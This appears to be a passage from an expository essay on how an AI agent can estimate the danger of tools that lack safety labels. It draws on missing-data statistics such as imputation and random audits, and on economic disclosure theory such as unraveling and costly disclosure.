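Between one assumed value and every possible value, an agent can try a range of plausible ones. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, do this with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome among missing patients with the odds among observed ones. For tools, with $p$ for the rate of danger among the labeled ones and $k$ for the odds ratio:

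$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Odds ratio $k$ | Danger among unlabeled tools | Danger overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 4.75 | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 34% | 23% |
| Infinite | 100% | 62% |

The row where $k$ is 1 corresponds to labels missing at random, and the first and last rows give Manski's bounds. The odds ratio $k$ differs from the likelihood ratio of omission because it compares unlabeled tools with labeled ones, while the likelihood ratio compares them with all tools. When $k$ is 4.75, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

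The table is most useful to an agent that knows what it would do at each level of danger. Suppose it would refuse any tool with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. Unlabeled tools reach that threshold when $k$ is about 2.1, so the agent only needs to know whether $k$ is above or below 2.1.

Sometimes the missing results make little difference to the conclusion. Higgins and colleagues applied the method to 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, two of which lacked results for 41% and 50% of their patients. Among patients with known outcomes, those on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on a placebo. The drug still did better than the placebo when they counted every missing patient as a failure, and when they counted every one as a success. Only an extreme case, in which the missing patients on the drug all failed to improve and those on the placebo all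 improved, left the benefit in doubt.

Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing plausible values based on why the data are missing. Mavridis and White (2019), in *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, suggest asking experts how they think the missing patients fared. An agent can do both. If 500 of the 600 unlabeled tools come from suppliers who never label anything, the agent might use an odds ratio of 1 for those and 10 for the other 100. It should then expect about 25 dangerous tools in the first group and 34 in the second, or roughly 10% of all 600. That estimate is almost exactly at the agent's threshold, and it depends on two guessed odds ratios.

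### Sixty inspections

The agent's owner, or the registry, could instead pick 60 of the 600 unlabeled tools at random and have someone read their code. Suppose 12 turn out to be dangerous. That is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. The estimate for the whole registry is

$$P(D) = 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.14$$

or 14%, with a range of about 9% to 21%. Without the audit the range was 2% to 62%.

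The odds of danger are 0.25 among unlabeled tools and 0.0526 among labeled ones, so $k$ is 4.75, with an interval from the audit of about 2.5 to 8.9. The whole interval is above 2.1, so the risk from an unlabeled tool exceeds the agent's 10% threshold. The audit is also strong evidence against labels being missing at random. If 5% of unlabeled tools were dangerous, the same rate as labeled ones, an audit of 60 would find 12 or more dangerous tools about once in 28,000 audits.

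A small audit can beat an elaborate model because it observes the one quantity that the records leave out. The model's answer depends on an assumption about that quantity, and neither more records nor better mathematics will correct the assumption if it is wrong. The audit's main error is sampling error, which the auditor can calculate and can halve by inspecting four times as many tools. The roughly ten-point margin on the audit's estimate is large, but the missing-at-random estimate was off by about 15 points and gave no sign of it. (*Nonignorable missing data* quotes the statistician Roderick Little's warning that complicated models can lull analysts into "a false sense of complacency" about this.)

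Survey statisticians call this double sampling and trace it to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a large example. A postal survey of nurses in California and Pennsylvania got about 53,000 replies, but most recipients never answered. The researchers picked 1,300 of these nonrespondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%. In California, 6.0% of the original respondents were men, compared with 10.6% in the follow-up. Combining the two samples cut the total error in that figure by about 70%.

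The follow-up didn't improve every estimate. Nurses in the two groups rated their hospitals almost identically, and because the combined estimate of those ratings gave so much weight to a small sample, it was about four times less accurate than the original replies alone. Smith points out that nobody could have known this without doing the follow-up.

Inspecting 60 tools is too much work for one assistant tidying one folder, but not for a registry or a company that runs thousands of agents. For MCP tools, the auditor should spread the sample over many servers. Tools by the same supplier probably share faults, so the auditor would learn much less from 60 tools on six servers than from 60 tools on 60 servers.

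### Audits that aren't random

Auditing an unrepresentative sample of tools can be worse than not auditing any. Suppose 120 of the 600 unlabeled tools are dangerous: 15 of the 300 open-source tools and 105 of the 300 closed ones. An auditor who inspects 60 open-source tools, because anyone can read their code, should expect to find three dangerous ones. That is 5%, the same as for labeled tools, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the labels are missing at random. An auditor who starts with the tools that users have complained about would probably overestimate the danger.

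The auditor can give tools different chances of selection, as long as every chance is known and above zero. For example, it could inspect closed tools at twice the rate of open ones and give each closed tool half the weight of an open one. *Double sampling for informatively missing data in electronic health record-based comparative effectiveness* (2022) adds that the second round works best when it collects data in a different way from the first, such as by telephoning patients whose electronic records have gaps. An email asking suppliers for their missing reports would mostly reach suppliers who had already ignored the form.

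When the auditor is refused access to some of the sampled tools, those tools stay unlabeled. If the auditor samples 60 tools, is refused access to 10, and finds 10 dangerous ones among the other 50, the rate in the sample is between 10/60 and 20/60, or 17% to 33%. Replacing the 10 with tools that are easier to inspect would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. The money is better spent on getting access to those 10. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes a similar choice in the Canadian Social Survey, which limited its expensive telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample.

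### When suppliers learn how the agent decides

All of these methods describe how suppliers behaved when the data was collected. If suppliers find out how the agent treats unlabeled tools, some will change what they label. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

Suppose the audit was accurate, so that 120 of the 600 unlabeled tools are dangerous, and the agent announces that it will refuse all unlabeled tools. Suppliers of safe tools now have a good reason to publish a report. If they publish reports for 400 of their 480 unlabeled tools, 80 safe tools and 120 dangerous ones remain unlabeled. The rate of danger among these is 60%, three times the audit's estimate, although no tool has changed.

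A lenient rule also leads to wrong estimates. If the agent announces that it will treat each unlabeled tool as having a 5% chance of being dangerous, the suppliers of the 20 tools with bad reports will want to withdraw those reports. If they all do, 140 of the 620 unlabeled tools will be dangerous, or 23%, and every remaining report will be good. An analyst who then assumed that reports were missing at random would estimate that no tool in the registry is dangerous.

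Manski's bounds on the overall rate still hold after both changes, because relabeling a tool doesn't change how dangerous it is. But they give no information about the unlabeled group on its own, and they too would go out of date if suppliers started building different tools.

How strongly real suppliers would react has to be measured. The closest evidence here is the South African survey, where a voucher worth 50 rand was associated with a 16-point rise in women's consent, so a fairly small incentive may change who discloses. An agent can repeat the audit once suppliers have had time to respond, and should do so before relying on an old estimate. If it then changes its rule to fit the new estimate, suppliers may respond again, so it also needs a rule that still works after they adapt. A later section constructs such a rule.

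## When silence should be read as the worst result

If suppliers respond to every change in how the agent treats missing labels, the agent needs to know where the responses stop. Economists worked this out for verifiable disclosure around 1980, in an argument they call unraveling. Under certain assumptions, every supplier discloses except those with the worst result, so the agent should read a missing label as the worst result.

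Buyers who can't tell good items from bad will pay a price based on average quality. That price is too low for sellers of above-average items, who may leave the market. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) looked at certification as an alternative to leaving and described it as a process that "unravels from the top down." Hart and Grossman (1980) studied disclosure in company takeovers in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, and Grossman (1981) generalized their result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used game theory to prove essentially the same theorem.

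### Scores from 1 to 5

Suppose a safety test scores items from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (safest), with equally many items at each score. Every supplier knows its item's score and can either show it for free or say nothing. The agent treats each item according to the score it expects the item to have, and suppliers want that expected score to be as high as possible.

If every supplier is silent, the agent expects a 3 from each. Suppliers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by showing their scores. Once they do, the average among the silent suppliers falls, and more suppliers have a reason to disclose.

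| Scores still silent | Average score of the silent | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The four rows are steps in an argument, so an agent can work through all of them the first time it sees an unlabeled item. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with the seller.

The argument also holds for a single seller, as in Grossman's example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three." Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six. A safety label that reads "scored 3 or higher" should therefore count as a 3, and one that reads "tested by an independent laboratory" but gives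 no score should count as a 1.

Silence implies the worst score no matter how common bad items are. Suppose 96 of 100 suppliers have a 5 and the other four have a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4. The average is 4.9, so buyers would at first assume that a silent supplier has about a 4.9. The 96 disclose because their score is higher than that, which leaves four silent suppliers with an average of 2.5. The suppliers with a 3 and a 4 then disclose, followed by the one with a 2, so only the supplier with a 1 stays silent.

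### Why no milder belief survives

In an equilibrium, no supplier could do better by changing what it discloses, and the agent's belief about silent suppliers is correct on average. The agent expects a silent supplier to have a score of $b$. The theorem is that in every equilibrium, $b = 1$ and every supplier with a score of 2 or better discloses it.

To see why, suppose $b$ were above 1. Every supplier with a 1 would stay silent, because silence would earn it more than its real score. Every supplier with a score above $b$ would disclose. The silent group would then include all the 1s and nobody above $b$, so its average would be below $b$, and the agent's belief would be wrong.

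Milgrom's proof uses averages instead. Let $b(s)$ be the score that the agent ends up expecting from a supplier whose true score is $s$, whether or not that supplier discloses. Since a supplier can always show its true score, $b(s)$ is never less than $s$. But the agent's expectations must average out to its prior, by the same law that makes a missing certificate count as evidence:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} b(s) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} s = 3$$

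If no supplier gets less than its true score and the two averages are equal, no supplier can get more than its true score either, so a supplier with a true score of 1 can't get a higher one.

A supplier with the worst result, a 1, has no reason to prefer silence or disclosure, because the agent treats it as a 1 either way. The theorem therefore allows some, all or none of the 1s to stay silent. If they all disclose, the agent never meets a silent supplier, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the agent should believe if it met one, because applying the rule would mean dividing by zero. The agent's belief is still constrained. If it expected a 2 from silent suppliers, the 1s would stop disclosing and prove it wrong.

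Grossman completes the argument by having buyers assume the lowest quality that fits what the seller has said, because only a seller of that quality could have found it best to say so little. Accidental silence is also evidence of a low score, because a supplier with a 5 loses four points by forgetting to disclose, while a supplier with a 1 loses nothing and so has less reason to be careful.

Wu (2022) extends the theorem in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, showing that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove any true statement, the sender always wants to move the receiver's response in the same direction, and the receiver has diminishing marginal utility.

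### Five assumptions

In their survey of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) point out that unraveling depends on several assumptions, often strong ones. Five of them matter most for safety labels.

**The supplier has the result.** A restaurant has a result after a hygiene inspection, and *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports that some cities send restaurants a scorecard they can post on the door. A hobbyist who wrote a file-tidying tool over a weekend may have no score to show because they never tested it.

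**The agent knows that the supplier has the result.** In a city that inspects every restaurant, diners know that each restaurant has an inspection result. But when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, outsiders couldn't tell which safety results it already had. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one with no result. Milgrom's model rules this out by letting the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which few real agents can do. An agent that can't verify this has to give silent suppliers what Jiang calls the "benefit of doubt" in the lecture slides *Module 4*.

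**Disclosure must be free and verifiable.** Both conditions hold for a supplier that already has a signed laboratory report and only needs to attach it to a listing. Grossman says the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and cost was an obstacle for some makers of electrical goods in the 1890s. Dranove and Jin recount that in 1894 American fire insurers founded a bureau, the predecessor of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical devices for a fee. A small manufacturer might know that its lamp was safe but find that the fee exceeded what the label would earn.

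An unknown supplier's MCP hints are unverified, because anyone can mark a tool read-only. In Grossman's model, sellers tell the truth because buyers can check the claim after the sale and enforce a guarantee. A buyer can return an underweight diamond, but an anonymous programmer's guarantee is worth little once the tool has deleted a folder. Economists disagree about certificates that are honest but sometimes wrong. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certification prevents full unraveling, while *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* shows that suppliers can still separate completely if the model includes buyers' decisions.

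**Every supplier wants to look safer.** A toy manufacturer selling to worried parents certainly does. A hospital with no empty beds may not bother, since a published low death rate would bring it patients it can't admit, and Dranove and Jin give this as a reason why some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to embrace report cards. They also discuss cigarettes. The maker of a less harmful brand might beat its rivals in a comparison but lose sales anyway, because the comparison would remind smokers how harmful all cigarettes are. (Dranove and Jin attribute this to the failure of a different assumption, that buyers already know how quality varies across the market.)

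Whoever controls the label may also prefer to sell a different product. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who uses disclosure to steer buyers toward more profitable items. A software marketplace that earns a bigger commission on one tool might omit a good score from another tool's listing.

An agent can also accidentally remove the incentive to disclose. Suppose it runs any tool with an expected score of at least 3 and refuses the rest. If all the suppliers in the example are silent, the average is 3, so the agent runs every tool and a supplier with a 5 gains nothing by showing it. Nobody discloses, and the expected score of a silent tool stays at 3. The agent could restore the incentive by giving higher-scoring tools more access to the user's files.

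**The agent reads a missing score as the worst score, and suppliers expect it to.** This holds when a company publishes a rule that its agents treat a tool with no score as a 1. If the company keeps the rule secret, suppliers won't respond to it. Among people, the inference often fails. Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and in their laboratory version of the 1-to-5 game, players guessed too high when they saw no score.

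Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the buyer has decided to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He rules it out as unreasonable because a buyer who sees precise evidence will want to use it. Ignoring every report is more plausible when the buyer is software, because a program will ignore even the best label if its code never reads the label field.

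### The case for assuming the worst

When the assumptions hold, a 1 is the only reading of silence that stays correct once suppliers know how the agent reads it. If the agent reads silence as a 1, every supplier with a 2 or better has a reason to disclose, so only the 1s stay silent. If it reads silence as a 3, the 1s and 2s have a reason to hide their results, so that reading is too high.

The worst-case reading also needs very little data, because the agent only has to know the lowest possible score. It doesn't need to know how many suppliers have that score or how often each kind of supplier leaves the label off. The estimates in the previous section required an audit or a guess about the unlabeled tools, and they could go out of date as soon as suppliers learned how the agent used them, whereas the worst-case reading becomes more accurate when suppliers learn of it.

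Safe suppliers have little reason to complain, because any of them can avoid being assigned the worst result by showing its own at no cost. The agent ends up with labels on nearly all items and can choose among them by score. Grossman concluded that governments don't need to require disclosure when it is free, but told readers to view this conclusion "with extreme caution" because the argument fails when disclosure has a cost.

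Silence is much stronger evidence of a bad result when the question was specific. Grossman observes that a buyer who wants a few particular facts can ask the seller for them, whereas a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. If our assistant asks for a tool's score on a named test, and the supplier has that score, a refusal suggests that the score is bad. If the assistant asks only whether there is anything it should know, an honest supplier may leave something out without realizing it.

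An agent that assumes the worst will never think an unlabeled item is safer than it is. This is an advantage if one bad tool could destroy something valuable and labeled alternatives are easy to find.

### Suppliers with nothing to show

The rule's weakness is that some suppliers of safe tools can't avoid the worst score. Suppose there are 1,000 tools, and 200 would get each score from 1 to 5 if tested. Half the suppliers at each score have never run the test. When the agent announces that it will treat a missing label as a 1, suppliers label the 400 tested tools that scored 2 or better.

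That leaves 600 tools without a label. If suppliers withhold the label when a tool scores a 1, the 600 consist of 100 tested tools that scored a 1 and 500 untested tools, only 100 of which would score a 1. The agent assumes all 600 would score a 1, so it is wrong about 400 of them, including 200 that would score a 4 or a 5. The average score of the unlabeled tools is about 2.7. If only a 1 counts as dangerous, an unlabeled tool has a 33% probability of being dangerous. A dangerous tool is twice as likely as a safe one to lack a label, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Full unraveling would make it infinite, because every safe tool would have a label.

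Announcing the rule again doesn't help, since the remaining safe suppliers have no score to disclose. (Some might decide to run the test, which a later section considers.) The agent would reject their tools for lacking a score, and it wouldn't do any job that needs a tool nobody has tested.

A small departure from the assumptions does less harm. If only one supplier in 20 at each score had no result, 240 tools would be unlabeled, and 200 of them, or 83%, would be 1s. The agent would be wrong about 40 tools out of 1,000, which may be acceptable because the rule keeps everyone else disclosing.

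An agent can sometimes tell by counting that unraveling hasn't happened. If it had, only items with the worst result would be unlabeled, so the share of unlabeled items couldn't exceed the share with the worst result. In Afsar's random sample of MCP tools, 58.8% had no hints. The protocol's cautious defaults already come close to assuming the worst about these tools, but full unraveling would mean that nearly six tools in ten were as dangerous as the hints can describe. It is far more likely that the assumptions behind unraveling fail, since strangers' hints aren't verifiable and many suppliers probably never think about them. The same argument rules out a worst-case reading of silence among the 13 AI developers in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, unless nine of them are tied for the most dangerous model.

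## How much silence proves when disclosure is costly or the supplier may know nothing

The worst-case reading of silence assumes every supplier has a result and can show it for free. If some suppliers have no result, or would have to pay to show one, some suppliers of fairly safe items also stay silent, and suppliers with bad results can hide among them. Economists modeled both situations in the 1980s, and an agent can use their models to calculate how dangerous an unlabeled item is likely to be.

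### Suppliers who may have no result

Managers often keep quiet about forecasts that would move their company's share price, even when publishing them wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that they do so because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended Dye's model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

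Suppose each item has a safety result $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest. With probability $q$, the supplier doesn't know $x$ and can't prove that it doesn't. Otherwise, the supplier knows $x$ and can disclose it for free. The agent treats each item according to how safe it expects the item to be.

Let $t$ be the safety that the agent expects from a silent supplier. Suppliers with results above $t$ show them, and suppliers with results below $t$ hide them. The silent group therefore contains everyone with no result, whose items have average safety $E[x]$, and everyone with a result below $t$. The agent's expectation is correct only if $t$ equals the average safety of this group:

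$$t = \frac{q\,E[x] + (1-q)\int_0^t x f(x)\,dx}{q + (1-q)F(t)}$$

Here $f$ is the density of the results and $F(t)$ is the share of them below $t$. Multiplying out and integrating by parts gives

$$q\,(E[x] - t) = (1-q)\int_0^t F(x)\,dx$$

The left side is what suppliers with no result lose because the agent suspects them of hiding something. The right side is what suppliers who are hiding something gain. As $t$ rises from 0 to the average, the loss falls to zero and the gain rises from zero, so the two are equal at exactly one value of $t$, which is always below the average.

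If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the condition becomes $q(\tfrac12 - t) = (1-q)\,t^2/2$, and the solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

A share $\sqrt{q}$ of all suppliers stay silent, and a share $1-\sqrt{q}$ of the silent ones are hiding a result. In the last two columns of the table, an item counts as dangerous if its result is, or would be, in the lowest tenth.

| Suppliers with no result ($q$) | Expected safety of a silent item ($t$) | Silent suppliers hiding a result | Likelihood ratio of omission | Probability that a silent item is dangerous |
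|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 91 | 91% |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 80% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 1.5 | 14% |

In the first row, 100 of 10,000 suppliers have no result and 900 hide theirs, so assuming the worst is nearly right. But if just 4% of suppliers have no result, an unlabeled item is as likely to be safe as dangerous.

Reading silence correctly also has the drawback that fewer suppliers disclose their scores. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 5, half the suppliers had no score. When an agent treated silence as a 1, every supplier with a score of 2 or higher disclosed it. The correct estimate for a silent supplier is about 2.6, and an agent that uses it gives suppliers with a 2 a reason to hide their scores as well.

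An agent that doesn't know which results suppliers are hiding can still find $t$ by calculating the silent group's average safety under every possible cutoff for hiding and taking the lowest average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that as the assumed cutoff rises, this average first falls and then rises, and that it is lowest exactly where it equals the cutoff. When $q$ is 0.25, for instance, the average is 0.35 at a cutoff of 0.2, 0.33 at the equilibrium cutoff of 0.33, and 0.37 at a cutoff of 0.6.

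The formula assumes that items with no result are as safe as the rest. If untested items averaged only 0.3 because careless suppliers tend not to test, $t$ would be 0.22 instead of 0.33 at $q = 0.25$. (Suppliers who avoid testing on purpose are the subject of the next section.)

Outsiders sometimes learn that a supplier had a result all along. Jung and Kwon point to managers who, only after investors have heard bad news elsewhere, publish information to show that things are less bad than investors fear. If a researcher criticizes a tool and the supplier responds the next day with a six-month-old test report, the agent should be more suspicious of that supplier's other missing labels. The report's date matters. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that people with undated evidence sometimes withhold it even when it is good and would immediately improve the audience's opinion.

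### Suppliers who must pay to disclose

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) gave a different reason for silence. In their models every supplier has a result, but showing it costs $c$, which may be a laboratory's fee or the time it takes to write a report. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) considers the most compelling cost to be the harm from revealing proprietary information that rivals can use.

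A supplier pays only if its result, minus the cost, is at least what the agent expects from a silent supplier. At the threshold $T$ the supplier is indifferent:

$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T]$$

If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average result below $T$ is $T/2$, so the threshold is $2c$ and the expected result of a silent supplier is $c$. If the cost is 0.1, suppliers with results below 0.2 stay silent, and their average result is 0.1. Even a perfect result is only 0.5 better than the average, so if the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses and the agent learns nothing from silence.

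To use this model, the agent has to convert the cost of a report from dollars to the 0-to-1 scale of its safety estimate. Suppose that raising the estimate from 0 to 1 would bring a supplier $10,000 in sales. A $1,000 report then costs 0.1 on that scale. For a supplier who could gain only $2,000, the same report costs 0.5, which is too much to justify disclosure whatever the result. A hobbyist who gives a tool away has no sales to gain, so almost any fee is too high.

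The two models can produce the same number of missing labels for different reasons:

| | 25% of suppliers have no result | Every supplier has a result, and showing it costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Items with no label | 50% | 50% |
| Silent suppliers hiding a result | 50% | 100% |
| Expected safety of a silent item | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Probability that it is in the most dangerous tenth | 20% | 20% |
| Probability that it is safer than average | 25% | 0% |

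An agent that only wants to avoid the most dangerous items doesn't need to know which model is right, because all of those items are unlabeled in both. The model matters to an agent looking for excellent items, because a quarter of the unlabeled items are safer than average if some suppliers have no result, but none are if cost is the only obstacle to disclosure.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Kevin Smith suggests using the cost model when outsiders can tell that a company has the information, as when it blacks out parts of a contract it has to file. Dye's model suits drug developers better, because investors can't predict when trial results will arrive. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since a company surely knows something about its own earnings.

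The agent can also compare markets where safety varies by different amounts. If results ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, a label costing 0.25 would be worth more to suppliers with good results, and the share of suppliers who stay silent would fall from a half to a quarter. In Dye's model, a wider range doesn't change that share. So if labels are more common where safety varies more, cost is probably part of the explanation.

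Kevin Smith points out that suppliers as a group lose by paying for labels, because labels don't change the agent's estimate of the average item. When a label costs 0.1, four-fifths of suppliers pay for one, and the average supplier ends up with 0.42 instead of 0.5. As a group, they would do better to agree never to disclose, so a whole trade may be silent for reasons that have little to do with danger.

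### Costs that only the supplier knows

Suppliers' costs differ, and outsiders rarely know them. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, unify the two models by giving each supplier a private cost drawn at random. If the cost is the same for everyone, theirs becomes the Jovanovic and Verrecchia model. If it is zero for some suppliers and infinite for the rest, it becomes Dye's, because an infinite cost has the same effect as having nothing to show. Writing $b$ for the safety that the agent expects from a silent supplier, the condition is

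$$b = E[x \mid x < b + c]$$

where the average now runs over costs as well as results.

When disclosure costs vary randomly, the result below which a supplier stays silent varies too, so a supplier with a low cost may publish a mediocre result while one with a high cost withholds a good one. Some costs may be negative, for example if a supplier could be sued for staying silent, and then suppliers publish bad results too.

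Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could have issued earnings forecasts. Companies often forecast bad news, which neither of the older models allows. The average estimated cost was 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, but costs varied so widely that about a third would be negative. Silence lowered expected earnings by only 0.11 standard deviations, which is far from the worst case, though this result concerns earnings, not safety. The estimates also assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the same data are consistent with a range of estimates.

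### When everyone pays anyway

Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can be an equilibrium even when disclosure is costly, contrary to the common claim among economists that any cost leads some suppliers to stay silent. If the worst possible result is counted as 0, full disclosure is an equilibrium whenever no supplier's cost exceeds its result. The agent reads silence as a 0, so a supplier with result $x$ and disclosure cost $c$ gets $x - c$ by disclosing and 0 by staying silent.

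A fixed cost $c$ fails this test when results run from 0 to 1, because suppliers with results below $c$ would lose by disclosing. A cost that rises with the result can pass it. Suppose disclosure costs each supplier 30% of its result, perhaps because a better result reveals more about how the supplier achieved it. Suppliers then disclose if $0.7x \ge b$. Silent suppliers have results from 0 to $b/0.7$, so their average is $b/1.4$, which is less than $b$ unless $b$ is 0. The only correct reading of silence is therefore 0, and everyone discloses, including the supplier with a perfect result, whose cost is 0.3.

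Even with a fixed cost of disclosure, every supplier can also choose to disclose if the worst results are extremely bad. The supplier at the threshold compares its own result with the average of everyone below it. When results are spread evenly, this gap shrinks to nothing near the bottom of the scale, so suppliers there won't pay to disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues contrast this with the Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal curve and no lowest value. For any threshold below the average, the gap is exactly 1, so a supplier will always pay a cost of less than 1. Tool safety might look like this if a few tools are catastrophic and the rest are merely flawed. In that case, a missing label would still be very bad news even if labels cost money.

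### Two correct readings of the same silence

If disclosing takes away 60% of a supplier's result instead of 30%, the agent can treat silence as a 0 or as a 0.5 and be right either way, with the same tools and the same loss from disclosing. If it treats silence as a 0, every supplier discloses, because keeping 40% of its result is better than nothing. If it treats silence as a 0.5, nobody discloses, because even a perfect result would leave the supplier with only 0.4.

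A fixed cost can also lead to several equilibria if results form clusters. In an example from Bertomeu and colleagues, disclosure costs 3, a third of the items have values around 2.7, and the rest have values around 7.4. There are three equilibria, in which an undisclosed item has an expected value of 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. At 2.9, most undisclosed items are from the low cluster, so owners of good items pay to disclose. At 5.8, most good items are undisclosed too, which keeps the expected value high enough that few owners have a reason to pay. A registry that mixes hobby projects with professional products might work the same way. If results instead have an even or bell-shaped spread, a fixed cost leads to only one equilibrium.

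Bertomeu and colleagues argue that suppliers will reach the equilibrium with the fewest disclosures. Suppliers could publicly propose that buyers interpret a missing label in the most favorable way. Exactly those suppliers who benefit from that interpretation would then stay silent, which makes the proposal believable. This is plausible if suppliers can make themselves heard. A large buyer might instead bring about the equilibrium with the most disclosures by announcing first that it will treat a missing label as a bad sign. An agent without such influence can count labels to see which equilibrium it is in.

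Readers who misunderstand labels can also cause multiple equilibria. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, suppose that readers interpret each disclosure with a random error. This helps suppliers with poor results, because readers partly confuse those results with better ones. If the error and the cost of disclosure each equal one standard deviation of the results, everyone discloses. Above a certain cost there are two equilibria, one with many labels and one with few. In the first, a higher cost leads to even more labels, because suppliers will pay it only if silence looks even worse. Bertomeu and colleagues use this to explain why so many companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics call expensive and unreliable. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a costly label is rare, or that a supplier without one has an innocent reason.

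### Penalties and independent reviews

Staying silent can be costly too. In January 2015 American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims about deaths and injuries. Kartik and colleagues cite this case, and their model includes the cost of concealing a result as well as the cost of disclosing one.

Suppose again that a quarter of suppliers have no result, but that hiding a result carries a penalty of 0.1. Suppliers then hide only results below 0.24, instead of 0.33, and the share of silent suppliers who are hiding a result falls from 50% to 42%. But the probability that a silent supplier's item is in the most dangerous tenth rises from 20% to 23%, because the suppliers who start disclosing are those with the least bad of the hidden results. If the penalty is at least 0.5, every supplier with a result discloses it. Silent suppliers are then only those with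 no result, and the probability that their item is in the most dangerous tenth is 10%, the same as for any other item.

Independent reviews also affect what a missing label means. If labels are costly, a supplier near the threshold has a better result than its silence suggests. It expects a review to at least partly correct the agent's impression, so it has less reason to pay for a label. If hiding a result is costly, a supplier near the threshold has a worse result than its silence suggests. It expects a review to reveal that, so it has more reason to disclose. Kartik and colleagues prove that a second source of information reduces disclosure when disclosing is costly and increases it when hiding is costly. It has no effect when neither is costly. An agent that can read good independent reviews of a tool should be less suspicious if the supplier hasn't paid for a certificate.

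### Good results that suppliers keep to themselves

Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, writing in *Silence is Safest* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, consider a supplier who dislikes risk and, unlike the suppliers discussed so far, doesn't know what its audience wants. For example, schools may want a strict web filter and research libraries a lenient one. If the supplier of a very strict filter published its blocking rate, it would please the schools but lose the libraries. If it stays silent, both assume the filter is somewhere in between. Suppliers at the two extremes therefore keep quiet, while those in the middle disclose. For this kind of label, silence suggests that a product is unusual, but not necessarily bad.

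A supplier may also withhold good news about demand for its product because the news could attract rivals as well as buyers. Kevin Smith describes a model in which companies disclose only moderate news for this reason. But Verrecchia notes that a competitor may take silence as a sign of strong demand and increase production, which can push the silent company into disclosing after all.

Showing a good result can even make a supplier look weak. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, give an example in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a certificate proves that it is above some standard $s$. The audience has also heard something about the item, perhaps by word of mouth, and better items are more likely to get favorable reports. If nobody shows certificates, a supplier of quality $x$ can expect a rating of $1/3 + x/3$. A supplier that unexpectedly shows one may look like the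 weakest that qualifies and get a rating of only $s$. If $s$ is below one half, every supplier with a certificate does better by not showing it.

Harbaugh and To found a similar pattern among economics professors in one American state who had doctorates. Only 6 of 128 at universities with doctoral programs used a title such as "Dr." in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. On course syllabi, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. This may also explain why top business schools are the least likely to publish their rankings, which Bond and Zeng cite as evidence for their own theory. Nearly every applicant prefers a higher-ranked school, so those schools almost certainly know what their audience wants.

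The effect disappears if the standard is hard to meet, if the audience expects little of the supplier, or if there are enough different grades. An agent should therefore infer little when a famous supplier doesn't display a certificate that is easy to get. It should give more weight to a missing certificate from an unknown supplier, or to a missing detailed score from any supplier.

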